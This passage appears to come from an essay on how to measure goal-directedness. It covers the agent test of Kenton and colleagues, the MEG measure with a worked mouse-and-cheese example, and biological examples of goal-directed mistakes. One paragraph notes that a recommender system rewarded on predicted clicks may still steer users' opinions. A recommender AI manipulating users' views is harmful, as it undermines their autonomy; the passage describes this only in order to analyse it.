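The test handles most of the misleading cases well. The bottle cap fails, and enlarging a heater doesn't change the result. Alice passes once she learns what the button does. An ordinary thermostat fails because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat keeps sending the same commands. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple systems often get their goal-directedness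 from the process that created them. The answer therefore also depends on where the tester draws the system's boundary.

The same reasoning applies to online recommender systems. One proposal to discourage them from manipulating users was to reward them for the clicks a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks. If that model is built from past data about real users, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and therefore the system's behaviour. By this test, the system is still trying to influence people's opinions.

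The test gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't measure how strongly an agent steers. It also depends on labelling some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and others as ordinary events. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that one can describe the same situation with or without those labels, and that the method finds an agent only with them.

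### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of degree instead, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It develops the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
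2. For each level of success the system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent agents of every level of competence, with no other assumptions about them.
3. Find which of them best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

In symbols,

MEG = max E[Σ (log π(d) − log 1/n)]

where d is the option the system actually chooses, n is the number of options, and π(d) is the probability that a policy from step 2 gives to d in those circumstances. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, E is the average over its actual behaviour, and the maximum is over the policies.

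In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single decision, the policies in step 2 choose each option with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's utility and β sets how competent the agent is. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives the two options weights of 2 and 1/2, and so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a coin toss. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats.

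| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same maximum score as one that always seeks it, because its behaviour is just as predictable. For testers who want to distinguish the two, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

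The 0.19 is also the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's move, but this match is specific to the example. MEG can be high even for a blind policy. If the cheese were always on the right and the mouse always went right, the mutual information would be zero and MEG would still be 0.69.

MEG does not depend on the strength of a system's actuators. A heat pump with three settings that always chooses the best one scores ln 3 = 1.10 nats per decision, whether its limit is 0.6 or 2 °C per hour. It gets the same score in a storm too strong for it to counter, because MEG depends on which settings the pump chooses, not on whether it succeeds. A bottle cap has only one option and scores ln 1 = 0. The score does depend on the number of options, so a pump with a hundred settings could score up to 4.6 nats per decision.

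The liver is a harder case. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects one variable only through a second, it is at least as goal-directed towards the second as towards the first. The liver affects Filan's bank balance only through the state of the blood, so it must score at least as high for the blood as for the bank balance. But the two scores can be equal, so the theorem doesn't rule out the bank balance as a goal.

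Two experiments tested MEG in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to get past a cliff to a goal square while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. In the first, MEG for the intended goal was 2.4 when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, and it fell almost to zero as the share of random moves rose to 90%. In the second, the agent always acted optimally while the goal area grew from one square to three. MEG fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach the goal.

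These results suggest that a few careless moves lower the score a great deal. The policies in step 2 avoid serious mistakes more than minor ones, whereas an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to waste a turn. A skilled agent that sometimes fails to make the move it intended could therefore score low if the tester records its accidental moves as choices.

MEG also depends on which variables the tester considers. Any system with fixed responses counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, and a system whose goal the tester hasn't thought of may seem to have none. The score describes behaviour only in the conditions tested, so it wouldn't reveal that a thermostat fails to adapt to a rewired heater. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG after such changes too, which would combine it with the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed.

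### Goals and mistakes

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that accounts of goal-directedness based on persistence and plasticity leave out its central feature, which is that a goal-directed action can be a mistake. It can come too early or too late, be too weak or too strong, or happen when it isn't needed.

Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that injuries normally expose, rather than to the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call such a signal a *marker*. Fatty deposits in an artery can present the same marker without an injury, and the platelets then form a clot that may block the artery. The chemistry is the same as in a successful clot, but this clot is a mistake. Similarly, an immune system may attack the body's own tissue persistently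 and by many routes. Critics of Nagel's account concluded that it would have to count destroying the body as the system's goal. For Hill and colleagues, the goal is still to destroy infections, and the attack is a mistake because the system can't distinguish one marker from the other.

*Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, lists three requirements for behaviour with a goal. The system has to begin an action in relation to the goal, adjust it when something interferes, and end it appropriately, whether by recognising success, persisting or giving up. Compensating for disturbances is only part of the second requirement.

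A defender of behavioural measures can reply that much of this is measurable. Suppose a tester presents two clotting systems with 100 injuries and 100 false markers each. The first clots every time, and the second clots for 98 of the injuries and 5 of the false markers. The first is ahead by 100 to 98 if the tester counts only clotted injuries, but far behind, with 100 mistakes to 7, if missed injuries and unneeded clots both count as mistakes. The tester can also score the clot's timing and size. Tests can cover when an action ends, too. Animals stop eating partly because the stomach stretches, hours before the food reaches their tissues, so a tester could inflate a balloon in the stomach and see whether the animal stops too soon.

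This reply works only if the tester already knows that clotting at a false marker is wrong. The tester cannot tell from the score whether the platelets' goal is to stop bleeding or to clot wherever they meet the marker. Sometimes the system's own corrections provide evidence of its goal. Young zebra finches learn a song from their fathers and practise it thousands of times, and certain neurons become more active when an attempt comes closer to that song. The bird seems to compare its singing with a standard of its own, and an experimenter can look for that standard in the same way as any other controlled variable.

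Platelets don't practise, so their standard must have another source. Barandiaran and Rama look for it in what a living thing needs to keep itself going, and other philosophers look for it in what natural selection favoured. A defender of behavioural measures can accept either answer and still use the scores to measure how strongly a system steers towards a given standard. But that means giving up the older claim that having a goal is just compensating for disturbances. A thermostat's standard comes from its owner, so a thermostat that fails by holding a room at 17 °C becomes successful if the owner decides that 17 °C is warm enough, even though the thermostat hasn't changed.
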